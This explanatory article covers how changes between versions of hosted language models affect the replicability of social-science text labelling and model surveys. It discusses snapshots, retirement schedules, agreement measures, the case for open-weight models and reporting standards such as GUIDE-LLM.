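# Model version drift in commercial language models and the reproducibility of social-science measurement

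## How social scientists measure with hosted language models, and what a model version is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Social scientists use these programs as measuring instruments. They send a model a speech, a news article or a survey question and store the response as data. Many use a hosted model, which runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They reach it through an API, an interface that lets a researcher's program send prompts and receive answers.

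Researchers need no special hardware to use a hosted model, but the company controls the model. It releases new versions, adjusts the systems that run them and eventually switches old ones off, so the same prompt and text can later produce a different answer. Version drift is the change in answers between successive versions of a model when the prompt, text and settings stay the same.

Researchers disagree about how to remedy version drift. Some want published work to use only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, store and run on their own hardware. Others accept hosted models if the author fixes the version and keeps full records. A third group would judge a replication by whether it produces a similar spread of results, and a fourth would use human coding to correct the model's labels. Much of the dispute depends on how much answers change between versions and whether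 those changes affect findings.

### Labelling texts and questioning the model

In the more common kind of study the model labels texts. A label is the category or score that a model or a human coder assigns: positive or negative sentiment, a place on a left–right scale, support for or opposition to some target. (Computer scientists call that last task stance detection. In what follows, "stance" means the political position that a model itself expresses.)

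Suppose a researcher wants to know whether legislators of party A attack a carbon tax on social media more often than legislators of party B. She starts with a codebook, the written rules that human coders follow. A post counts as "against" if it opposes the tax or calls for its repeal. Any other post, including one that reports news about the tax, counts as "other". Trained coders apply the codebook to a sample of posts, and their decisions become the gold labels, the standard for judging the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to keep this sample out of the prompt's examples and to decide in advance how much agreement the study needs.

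The researcher then turns the codebook into a prompt. The system prompt stays the same for every post and describes the context, the task and the permitted answers, while the user prompt holds the post itself. Suppose a post complains about another heating bill that nobody in the district can pay, and ends "Scrap it." The researcher's program sends both prompts through the API, along with the name of a model and a few settings. The model returns "against", and the program stores a 1. Another version might return "other", since the post never names the tax, and the program would store a 0. After coding several thousand posts this way, the researcher regresses the column of ones and zeros on party. She publishes the coefficient, called the downstream estimate, which here is the difference between the parties in the share of hostile posts.

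The other use is to question the model itself. A researcher sends it items from a political questionnaire, such as whether the government should raise taxes on the rich, asks for an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and averages the scores to place the model on a scale. She must decide how to handle refusals and answers that take no side. She has no gold labels to compare against, because no human coder can say what the model's "true" opinion is. In a labelling study, a new model version is a new instrument applied to the same posts, so any shift threatens the measurement. A shift may be a finding in a questionnaire study, where the model is the object under study, but every earlier claim about what "ChatGPT" thinks then applies only to the older version.

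### Aliases, snapshots and retirement

The model name in an API call identifies the measuring instrument, but some names are more exact than others. A snapshot is a version with a dated identifier, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which the company presents as unchanging until it is retired. An alias is a name without a date, such as `gpt-4o`, which the company can point to a newer snapshot. OpenAI has offered three dated snapshots of GPT-4o, so if a paper reports only "gpt-4o", it can be hard to work out which one the researchers used. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user asked when `gpt-4o` had begun to point to the August 2024 snapshot. The reply listed only where each alias pointed at the time.

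A company retires a snapshot by withdrawing it, after which nobody outside the company can ordinarily run it. Most of the dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public record of withdrawals. In the older snapshot names, four digits give the month and day, so `0613` means 13 June.

| Family | Version | Retirement announced | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and early GPT-3.5 | `davinci`, `text-davinci-001` to `-003` | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 |
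| GPT-3.5 | `gpt-3.5-turbo-0301` | 13 June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 | `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613` | 6 November 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 | `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 (scheduled) |
| GPT-3.5 | `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 (scheduled) |
| GPT-4 | `gpt-4-0314` | 13 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 | `gpt-4-0613` | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 (scheduled) |
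| GPT-4 Turbo | `gpt-4-1106-preview`, `gpt-4-0125-preview` | 26 September 2025 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09` | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 (scheduled) |
| GPT-4o | `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 (scheduled) |
| GPT-4o | `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |
| GPT-4.1 | `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |

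By November 2026, OpenAI had removed the September and October shutdowns from its list of upcoming shutdowns. The record is inconsistent in places. For example, it lists `gpt-4-1106-preview` twice, once with a March date and once with an October date, and a user replying to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* on the company's forum pointed out that OpenAI had already shut the model down in March.

OpenAI has kept some snapshots available longer than it first announced, and has given less notice for others than it normally promises. It first planned to retire the March 2023 snapshots on 13 September 2023, but postponed this to June 2024 at the earliest after customers objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI extends support for key models to 2024 after user outcry*. `gpt-4-0314` lasted until 2026. OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, although it promises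 at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

Replicators can lose access to a model before its shutdown date. From 10 January 2024, OpenAI restricted `gpt-4-0314` to customers who already used it, so someone with a new account could not use it to check a published GPT-4 study, even though the model stayed open for more than two years after that. However, OpenAI says that some customers may be able to keep a model running after its shutdown by arranging with its sales team to rent dedicated capacity.

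Dated snapshots still exist, but mostly for older models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` as the default snapshot, and the dated version of GPT-5.1 is due to run until April 2027. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated name `gpt-6-astra`. The company also used undated names when it announced GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

Up to Claude 4.5, Anthropic's model identifiers included a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and a shorter alias pointed to the most recent snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the undated identifier has itself been the snapshot since Claude 4.6, so the company does not update the weights or configuration behind it and releases any new version under a new name. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine the probabilities it computes.) Google promises less for its Gemini models. A "stable" name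 such as `gemini-3.6-flash` points to a specific model, and such models "usually don't change", while a name ending in "latest" is switched to the newer model with every release.

An undated name can thus refer to a fixed version at one company and be a pointer that moves between versions at another. OpenAI has used undated names as pointers at least some of the time. In January 2026 it moved `gpt-realtime-mini` and several other undated names for audio models to newer snapshots, according to its *Changelog*.

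### Five reasons why an answer changes

The first of them is **random sampling**, and it needs no change on the company's side at all. To produce the next token (a word or a piece of one), a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Fang and colleagues liken this to a logistic regression with thousands of predictors that the model computes for itself, and with one possible outcome for each token. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, written *T*, controls how much chance enters the draw. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability is

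P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that for the heating-bill post only two tokens matter, "against" with a score of 1 and "other" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "against" with probability 0.73, so that about 27 runs in 100 return the opposite label. At 0.5 the probability rises to 0.88, and at 0.1 it exceeds 0.9999. The formula has no value at zero; by convention the program then simply takes the token with the highest score.

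Researchers who label texts have therefore tended to set the temperature to zero. Anthropic has recommended values near zero for analytical and multiple-choice tasks, but has warned that even 0.0 does not make results fully deterministic, partly because the servers' arithmetic can vary between runs. On many recent models, researchers can no longer set the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which is the intermediate text it generates before it answers. Reasoning cannot be turned off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. An old script that sets the temperature to zero may then run without an error but still sample at random.

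The **serving system** can change a model's answers even when the weights stay the same. A request passes through a router, safety classifiers and the code that samples tokens. Anthropic says that updates to these parts occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and that such an update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model identifier starts to behave unexpectedly. In February 2026 OpenAI reworked its serving software so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40 per cent faster with unchanged weights. The company did not say whether any answers changed. In September 2026 it repaired an image-processing fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. That repair could change answers, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A scholar who used either model to code campaign posters before and after the repair would have been measuring with two different systems under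 the same model name.

OpenAI announced that repair. A **silent change** is one that the provider does not announce. The model name stays the same but the answers differ, and researchers learn of the change only if they notice the difference. The cause may be the serving system, the weights or a default setting, and researchers cannot tell which from outside. Fang and colleagues list silent change among the main risks of proprietary models. Such changes are easier to suspect than to prove. In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. Anthropic denied that it had made any changes in order to divert computing power to other projects, but that denial does not cover changes with other causes. The complaints were impressions from engineering work.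 To establish a silent change, someone must have put the same questions to the same model name before and after it.

**Replacement by a new version** is announced, so researchers who read the announcements can know about it. A researcher may choose the newer model, or the provider may switch an alias she already uses to it. OpenAI introduced the alias `chat-latest`, which follows the model in ChatGPT, on 5 May 2026, and recorded new versions behind it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. A study that ran from May to December under that name would have mixed six versions. A newer version may also do worse on a given task. When OpenAI extended the life of its March 2023 snapshots, it admitted that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse" (quoted in The Decoder).

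**Retirement** ends a model version's series of answers, so researchers who want to continue must switch to another model. The company recommends a successor, but that recommendation can change. In August 2026 OpenAI directed users of the o3 snapshot to GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November it was directing them to GPT-6.1 Sol. Two teams following this advice to repeat the same o3 study, one in August and one in November, would have used different models.

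### Replicability and robustness

These changes can affect both the replicability and the robustness of a published result. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) define these terms in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, building on work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling. A result is replicable if the same data, code and model give the same reported result, and robust if the same data give a similar finding under other reasonable models, versions or prompts. They use "reproducibility" to mean that the same model gives similar findings on new data.

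Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that some disciplines and authorities swap the meanings of "replicability" and "reproducibility". They cite a 2019 report of the US National Academies, which uses "reproducibility" to mean recomputing a result from the same data and code. Someone who complains that hosted models are "not reproducible" may therefore mean either thing, and the complaint often covers every worry about the method at once.

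The distinction between replicability and robustness matters when a model is retired. While `gpt-4-0613` was running, a sceptic could test replicability by sending the original posts to the original model. Once the model is retired, she can send them only to a different model, which tests robustness. If the results differ, she cannot tell whether the first study contained a mistake or whether the difference comes only from the change of model.

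### Accuracy and agreement in numbers

Whether two sets of labels match is a matter of degree, and researchers report it with a handful of measures. Suppose trained coders and a model have both labelled the same 100 posts about the carbon tax:

| | Model: "against" | Model: "other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: "against" | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Gold label: "other" | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

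Accuracy is the share of posts on which the model matches the gold label, here (12 + 74) / 100 = 0.86. This figure makes the model look better than it is, because most posts are "other". A program that answered "other" every time would score 0.80 without detecting any hostile posts.

F1 measures performance on one category. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's "against" labels that are right (12 / 18 = 0.67), and recall, the share of truly hostile posts that the model finds (12 / 20 = 0.60). Here F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 0.60 / (0.67 + 0.60), or 0.63. The program that always answers "other" gets zero. Researchers often average F1 across categories and call the result macro-F1. The F1 for "other" is 0.91, so macro-F1 is 0.77.

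Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If the coders and the model had assigned labels independently, each at their own rate, they would have agreed on a share of 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.692 of the posts. Kappa divides the observed agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it, which gives (0.86 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.55. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

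Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it pools the two sets of labels because it treats them as interchangeable. Observed disagreement is 0.14. Of the 200 pooled labels, 38 are "against" and 162 are "other", so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 38 × 162 / (200 × 199) = 0.309. Alpha is 1 − 0.14 / 0.309, again about 0.55. It barely differs from kappa in a table this simple, but it also handles more than two coders, missing labels and ordered scores.

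Kappa and alpha need no gold labels, so a researcher can use them to measure how far an old and a new version of a model agree, though a high value would not show that either version is right. No single threshold suits every task. Fang and colleagues base their expectations for a model on how well human coders agree. In their example, four expert annotators coded how specific students' study goals were and reached an agreement score above 0.85, so Fang and colleagues expect about the same from a model. They consider near-perfect agreement an unrealistic target for a model when human coders agree only moderately.

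The regression depends on how the errors are split between the parties, which none of these measures shows. Suppose each party wrote 50 of the 100 posts and, by the gold labels, 10 of each party's posts are hostile, so the true difference is zero. If the model's 8 misses are all in party A's posts and its 6 false alarms are all in party B's, it labels 4 per cent of A's posts and 32 per cent of B's as hostile. Accuracy is still 0.86, but the researcher reports a false gap of 28 percentage points.

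## The case for using only open-weight models

Some researchers argue that social science should rely on open-weight models, because nobody else can check a result that depends on a model only its owner can run, alter or withdraw. Once a company has retired a hosted model, a reader who doubts a result like the 28-point gap can rerun the regression on the stored labels, but she cannot use the same model to label the posts again.

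### Who makes the case, and how much they ask for

The political scientist Arthur Spirling argued in *Nature* in 2023 that researchers should use open-weight models, because science needs tools that outsiders can inspect and audit. The next year he, Alexis Palmer and Noah Smith published a short piece titled *Using Proprietary Language Models in Academic Research Requires Explicit Justification*. Also in 2024, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling recommended open-weight models because, among language models, they come closest to allowing true replication. In psychology, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues ask researchers to prioritise open models and to standardise what they report about any model they use (*Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, 2026).

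These proposals differ in strictness. A rule of explicit justification would still let researchers use a hosted model if they explained why no open one would do, whereas a journal that accepted only open-weight models would go further. Few venues have taken up the question. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) know of only one relevant policy, that of ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review in computational linguistics and tells reviewers not to demand comparisons with closed models. Using only open-weight models is the strictest position, and most of the arguments below support a strong default more clearly than a ban. Palmer and Spirling each wrote or co-wrote three of the four pieces in the previous paragraph, so the agreement among those pieces is weaker evidence than four independent judgements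 would be.

### Exact repetition and dependence on one tool

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling sort coding methods by whether another researcher can regenerate the results exactly and by what they call fragility, which is whether a replication depends on access to one particular system.

Political scientists have long replicated statistical work by publishing the data and code, a standard that Barrie and his co-authors trace to a 1995 article by Gary King. Anyone who runs the code should get the same coefficient, but only if she can recreate the original computing environment. In crowdsourced coding, which Benoit and colleagues developed for political texts in 2016, a researcher pays many online workers to code the same texts and combines their answers. Exact repetition is impossible because nobody can hire the same workers again, but a new crowd on another platform should produce similar averages,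 close to those of experts.

According to Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, hosted models do badly on both counts, because a researcher cannot make one regenerate its output exactly and the company can change it or switch it off. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, similarly contrast hosted models with human coders. If a coder leaves the carbon-tax project, the researcher can train someone else on the same codebook, but when a company retires a model, nothing guarantees that any successor will behave like it.

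The results of many labelling studies can be checked without the model. If the author has published the posts and the labels, a sceptic can hire coders to read the posts and count the mistakes. She cannot establish whether the stated model and prompt produced those labels, or whether the author ran several versions and kept the most convenient one. Questionnaire studies are harder to check. If the finding is that a certain version of GPT-4 gave answers favouring higher taxes on the rich, there is no source text for human coders to reread, and once that version is retired, the only evidence is the author's own file of answers.

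### What a closed model conceals

Michaelov and colleagues raise problems beyond model retirement. They define a closed model as one that turns input text into output text by a hidden procedure. An open-weight model, in their definition, comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a full description of its architecture and enough code to compute the probability of every possible next token. They then explain three ways a closed model weakens the conclusions a scientist can draw.

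Anyone who makes a general claim about a model assumes that its past answers are informative about whatever carries the same name today. That assumption can fail when the model changes, which Michaelov and colleagues call the versioning problem. They cite a test of whether numbers are prime, on which results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. They say a company could reduce the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving trustworthy assurances on both points, but they know of no company that does all this. Dated snapshots partly meet the first condition. The larger gaps are in lasting access and in assurance, since an outsider has to take the company's word that a snapshot has not changed. Michaelov and colleagues still advise researchers to report the version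 and the date of their runs, but mainly so that readers know when not to expect the same behaviour.

The credit assignment problem is that a researcher cannot tell which part of a closed system produced an answer. Besides the language model, the system may contain a hidden system prompt, content filters, web search or a concealed stage of reasoning. Adding a calculator, for instance, can raise a system's arithmetic scores even if the language model has not improved. How much this matters depends on the study. The researcher who codes carbon-tax posts needs correct labels, and it doesn't matter whether the weights or a filter produced them, as long as the whole system stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues accept that if the versioning problem were solved, researchers could evaluate closed systems as complete commercial products, but could not explain why the systems behave as they do.

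The problem is harder to set aside in research on a model's stance. Suppose a chatbot that used to support higher taxes on the rich now declines to take a side. Its weights may have changed in training, the company may have added a hidden instruction to stay neutral, or a filter may be intercepting political questions. A paper reporting that "the model has moved to the centre" would describe the product correctly, but the model itself may not have changed. With an open-weight model, a researcher can remove the system prompt or write her own, and see how each change affects the answers.

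The third obstacle, the information restriction problem, is that a fully closed model returns only text. In the earlier example, the model gave the heating-bill post a probability of 0.73 of being "against" the tax. A researcher with the weights can get that number from a single run, and she could send every post with a probability near one half to a human coder. If she sees only the text, she must estimate the probability by running the model repeatedly, and a hundred runs on one post would give her a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Asking the model how sure it is does not solve this because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, a confidence stated in words may not match the probability the model computed.

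Under their framework, a closed model is good enough for some work, such as existence proofs, which show that some model can do a task at all, and generating candidate solutions that somebody can verify independently. A label that a trained coder confirms looks much like a verified candidate, which suggests that the objection to closed models weakens as the share of human-checked labels rises. In most labelling projects that share is small, because researchers use the model to avoid reading everything themselves.

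### Repeated runs over several months

In their working paper *Replication for Language Models*, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling also measured how much answers vary in practice. Palmer's CV listed the paper as under review (Palmer 2025). Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe its design and results in some detail.

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeatedly gave the same model the same labelling tasks over several months. In a separate exercise, they repeated a task many times and averaged the output. In both exercises, the results varied enough to affect the downstream estimates and their statistical significance. They also found sizeable differences when they gave the same task to different models and different versions.

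Changing very few labels can affect whether a result is statistically significant. Suppose the carbon-tax researcher codes 1,000 posts from each party, and the model marks 200 of party A's and 164 of party B's as hostile. The difference is 3.6 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.04, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the model no longer marks five of party A's posts as hostile the next month, the difference falls to 3.1 points and the p-value rises to about 0.07. Only one label in 400 has changed, but the result is no longer significant. That is a real problem for a discipline that publishes by thresholds, but it is much less serious than a coefficient changing sign, and a count of results that lost or gained significance does not distinguish between the two.

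Barrie, Palmer and Spirling had both language models and crowd workers do the coding in repeated rounds over several months. The models' results varied more from round to round than the crowd's, with one exception. The researchers had installed a copy of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, locally, and its results varied less than the crowd's.

This is what one would expect if the companies' control over hosted models causes some of the trouble, since nobody could alter the local copy between rounds, but it is not proof. Whoever runs a model locally also controls the hardware, the software and the way tokens are sampled, so the comparison does not separate changes made by a provider from ordinary randomness. It also rests on a single open-weight installation. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling discuss the wording of prompts but did not vary it, so a researcher cannot tell from the Llama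 result how much the labels would change if she rephrased the codebook. A stable model can also be wrong, since a frozen model that mislabels the heating-bill post as "other" will do so every month. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that a perfectly stable measure can yield a coefficient that is consistently wrong.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera take the Llama result as a sign that open-weight models are more robust, and that the problem may lie more with proprietary models than with language models in general. The second point is fair. But by their own definitions, Llama's stable results show replicability, not robustness. Keeping a copy of Llama does not make another model's results match.

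### Several models against one pool of coders

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera agree with most of the diagnosis but object to the comparison with people. They argue that Barrie, Palmer and Spirling measured machine variation across several different models but human variation within one pool of crowd workers. A single pool will naturally show less variation than a set of distinct models.

Invented figures make the point easier to see. Suppose three models and one crowd each estimate the percentage of hostile posts in the same collection, once a month for three months:

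| Coder | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 17 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Model B | 21 | 21 | 22 | 1 |
| Model C | 25 | 24 | 25 | 1 |
| Crowd | 19 | 21 | 22 | 3 |

Each model, taken alone, varies less than the crowd. Together, the nine model results range from 17 to 25 per cent, a spread of 8 points against the crowd's 3, because the models differ from one another. The human results come from only one pool of coders, so they include no comparable differences. A second pool, such as three graduate students whom the researcher trained herself, might have found 27 per cent.

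Timoneda and Vallejo Vera say that nobody knows how human coding would compare if it were tested the same way, with several pools of coders or three new research assistants each month. There is reason to think that the choice of coders matters. In tests on texts from management research, Cheng and colleagues found that experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on the agreement measure. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that human coding was never exactly repeatable either. Two trained coders produce different labels from the same codebook, and a coder who returned to the texts after a year would probably change some of her own labels.

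The objection is sound against the broad claim that language models are less dependable coders than people, but it weakens the case for open weights much less. That case needs a comparison of one model's rounds with one crowd's or another model's, which is what the local Llama result provides. The crowd's rounds may include some variation between coders, because a researcher who recruits again months later will not get exactly the same workers. If the Llama varied less than the crowd, part of the gap may reflect this turnover, which is a real feature of crowd coding but not a sign of careless work.

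### Running and keeping the model

Open weights make a fixed version possible but don't guarantee one, because the publisher can update the files or take them down. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and, if they have the space, to store a copy they can share if the licence allows. They also ask researchers to record their hardware and software, because the same weights can give different answers on different machines. One common cause is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that a large model fits on a smaller computer. As a result, two teams that both report using "Llama" may have run different approximations of it.

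The researcher, or someone she trusts, also has to run the model. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie found that open weights and a temperature of zero do not guarantee reproducible results when a routing service passes requests to various hosting companies. A study that uses an open-weight model served by somebody else still depends on that host, although the researcher can take the weights elsewhere.

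Michaelov and colleagues limit their claims to users with sufficient computing resources, and a political science department may not have the hardware for the largest open models. A replication archive containing a model that few readers can run is better than one with only the name of a discontinued API model, but it does not give every reader a practical way to check the results. An open-weight-only rule could also push researchers towards small models for reasons unrelated to measurement. Fang and colleagues do not propose a general requirement, but present local open-weight models as an important alternative for projects that prioritize reproducibility, transparency, privacy or long-term archiving.

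Even with a model's weights, a researcher cannot answer some questions about it. She can establish that the model leans left, and that it will lean equally far left next year, and still be unable to say which training texts caused this. Michaelov and colleagues note that research into a model's inner mechanisms may also need the training data or the training code, and a model can count as open-weight even if neither is released.

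### Whether open models label as accurately

If closed models label texts much better, a rule against them would trade one kind of error for another. In early evidence, closed models had a modest lead. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, collected tweets from about 360 American news organisations and had three trained assistants code 1,000 of them for each of two tasks. The first task was to decide whether a tweet was political, and the second was to decide whether it contained an "exemplar", a person the journalist mentions in connection with the story, such as a witness or a passer-by with an opinion. The assistants agreed closely on both, with reliability scores of 0.86 and 0.84.

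The researchers then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against several open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Google's FLAN-T5-XXL, on 200 tweets per task. The OpenAI models generally did better, but often by only a few percentage points, and in some set-ups an open model did better. With 200 tweets and an accuracy of 0.85, the margin of error is about five points either way, so many of the small gaps could be due to chance. Both open and closed models had larger failures. FLAN-T5-XXL did well on political content but worst of all on exemplars under most conditions. GPT-4, given a generic prompt and no worked examples, found only about one in ten of the tweets that contained an exemplar.

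A third kind of tool did best. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hand-coded tweets, using DistilBERT, a small open model that represents a text as numbers and does not write answers. No language model came near it on exemplars, and only GPT-4 matched it on political content. They conclude that researchers face no trade-off between accuracy and open science, because the most accurate tool was also one that anybody can store and rerun. The drawback is that the classifier needed hand-coded tweets to learn from, whereas the language models needed few examples or none. The study covers one English-language dataset, and its models are several generations old, so the size of the gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B is of historical interest. The age of the models also strengthens the case for open weights, because both OpenAI models have since come up for retirement,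 while anyone who kept the files can still run the open ones.

Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct test of what a researcher would lose by switching to open-weight models. Their paper, updated in April 2026, compares language models on nine classification tasks from management research, including two-category, multi-category and multi-label tasks. For every task on which a closed model performed best, they found at least one open-weight backup whose performance was not statistically distinguishable from the best model's in a regression comparing the models. No single model was best at every task, so a researcher has to look for a backup for each one.

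The result considerably weakens the claim that good labelling requires a closed model, but a test on too few texts can miss a real difference. Cheng and colleagues consider 100 to 200 documents typically sufficient for assessing a model. Suppose a researcher tests two models on 150 posts with gold labels. Only the closed model is right on 20 posts, only the open model is right on 11, and on the rest they are both right or both wrong. The closed model leads by 9 posts, or 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to 13 points. Because the interval includes zero, the researcher reports no detectable difference, yet the data are also compatible with a serious loss of accuracy from using the open model. With 600 posts and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 2 to 10 points, and the test would detect the closed model's lead. A researcher who wants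 to show that a backup is good enough should decide beforehand how large a loss she can accept, then code enough posts for the whole interval to fall within that limit.

She may also be able to recover lost accuracy by revising the coding guidelines instead of changing models. When Cheng and colleagues revised the guidelines over several rounds for six of their tasks, agreement between the models and the human coders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.1 to 0.5 higher than with guidelines written in one go. An increase near 0.5 would turn a useless measure into a respectable one. A department that cannot afford the best closed model, or does not want to depend on it, may gain more from spending another week on the codebook.

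Even if the backup is as accurate as the closed model, it may produce different regression coefficients, because its mistakes may fall differently on the two parties. To learn whether the backup can replace the closed model, she has to run both on the full set of posts and compare the coefficients while the closed model is still available.

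## The case for closed models with fixed versions and full records

On this view, a closed model is acceptable if a researcher calls a fixed version rather than an alias that the company can redirect to another version, reports the version, prompts and settings, and deposits the model's raw answers with her data. A company usually keeps a fixed version running for a year or more, and in that time she can record nearly everything about how she used it. Few people argue for this position at length. It appears mostly in reporting checklists, journal rules and coding protocols written on the assumption that many researchers will keep using hosted models.

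### Re-running the analysis and re-running the labelling

After a model is retired, anyone can still run the carbon-tax researcher's regression script on her saved labels, but it is no longer possible to send her 2,000 posts to the same model again and compare the new labels with the saved ones.

A sceptic can use the saved labels to try a different regression. Re-running the original analysis can expose dropped rows or a wrong standard error, but not a mistake made before the labels existed. If the researcher's program cut long posts off after the first sentence, or sent a prompt that differs from the printed one, the regression will still reproduce perfectly. Re-running the labelling would probably reveal both faults.

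Political scientists drew this distinction before they used language models. In their work on crowdsourced coding, Benoit and colleagues wrote that replicating an analysis "sets a far weaker standard" than reproducing the data collection. Janz quotes the passage in *Towards A More Comprehensive Replication Standard In Political Science*.

### What the GUIDE-LLM checklist covers

The most widely backed list of what to record is GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist for behavioural and social scientists. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published it in July 2026 in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). They chose the items through a Delphi study, in which experts vote independently in rounds and the organisers revise the list between rounds.

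A core team of ten drafted 29 candidate items. In September and October 2025, 68 experts rated each one from −2 ("strongly exclude") to +2 ("strongly include"). The team deleted an item on environmental impact, which averaged −0.5, and merged several others, leaving 22. Between November 2025 and March 2026, 80 experts voted on whether to include each item, which required more than two-thirds of the votes. The table shows the items most relevant to version drift.

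| Item | What authors report | Votes to include (per cent) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| B.1 | Provider, model, size, exact version or identifier, date of access | 100.0 | Required |
| B.2 | Access through an API, a website or a local copy; separate calls or one long chat | 85.0 | Required |
| B.3 | Settings such as temperature, token limit, seed and number of runs | 93.8 | Required |
| B.5 | Whether the model kept a memory between sessions | 78.8 | Required |
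| C.1 | Exact prompts | 98.8 | Required |
| C.2 | System-wide instructions | 87.5 | Required |
| F.1 | Whether the code for the model calls is public | 85.0 | Required |
| F.2 | Conversation transcripts | 66.2 | Optional |
| B.6 | Reasons for choosing this model | 53.8 | Optional |
| E.3 | Comparison with other models or methods | 48.8 | Optional |

The other seven required items cover the purpose of the model, the degree of automation, customisation, personal data, human validation, the processing of answers and competing interests.

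Only item B.1 on the *GUIDE-LLM* form won every vote. According to the form's notes, authors should give the full model name rather than a generic label such as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4". Feuerriegel and colleagues report that, in their experience as supervisors and reviewers, authors often leave out exact versions and prompts.

Completing B.1 can still leave the version uncertain if the researcher used a moving alias such as `chat-latest`. According to the notes on B.3, researchers should report the temperature, which many recent models no longer accept, and the level of reasoning effort. Feuerriegel and colleagues call reporting the settings a necessary first step but concede that it does not guarantee full reproducibility.

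The item on transcripts got 53 of 80 votes, one short of the threshold. The item on reasons for choosing a model, which is closest to the rule of explicit justification that Palmer, Smith and Spirling proposed, got 43. An author can therefore complete the required items without saying why she used a closed model, even though Barrie, Spirling and McLoughlin, who have all argued for open models, were on the core team. Several experts told the organisers informally that they had voted for items that apply to most studies and left out others they still considered important, so the vote was not a verdict against open models.

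Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge limits to the consensus. The voters are also the paper's authors, and the organisers offered co-authorship in return for taking part. The core team wrote the candidate items, the panel added none, and nobody could abstain in the final round. Of the 80 voters, 68 worked in North America or Europe. The form is best read as the minimum that researchers experienced with these models were willing to require of one another.

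### What journals require

Leading journals in political science already require that others be able to re-run the analysis. The American Journal of Political Science requires authors to deposit verification files before an accepted article goes into production (AJPS 2023). The American Political Science Review's *Reproducibility guidelines* require the raw data and any API code used to collect it. If the full process is slow or needs unusual software, authors must also provide an "analysis dataset" from which others can produce the tables directly. In a labelling study, that would be the file of saved labels. In economics, the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires the programs that turn raw data into analysis data, even when authors cannot share the raw data.

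The guidelines of Political Analysis (2025) require authors who generate data with a program to supply both the program and the original data it collected. No rule names language models, but this one comes close to covering them. For the carbon-tax study, it would mean supplying the labelling script and the model's answers. Authors who use human coders must likewise deposit the coders' instructions and original responses.

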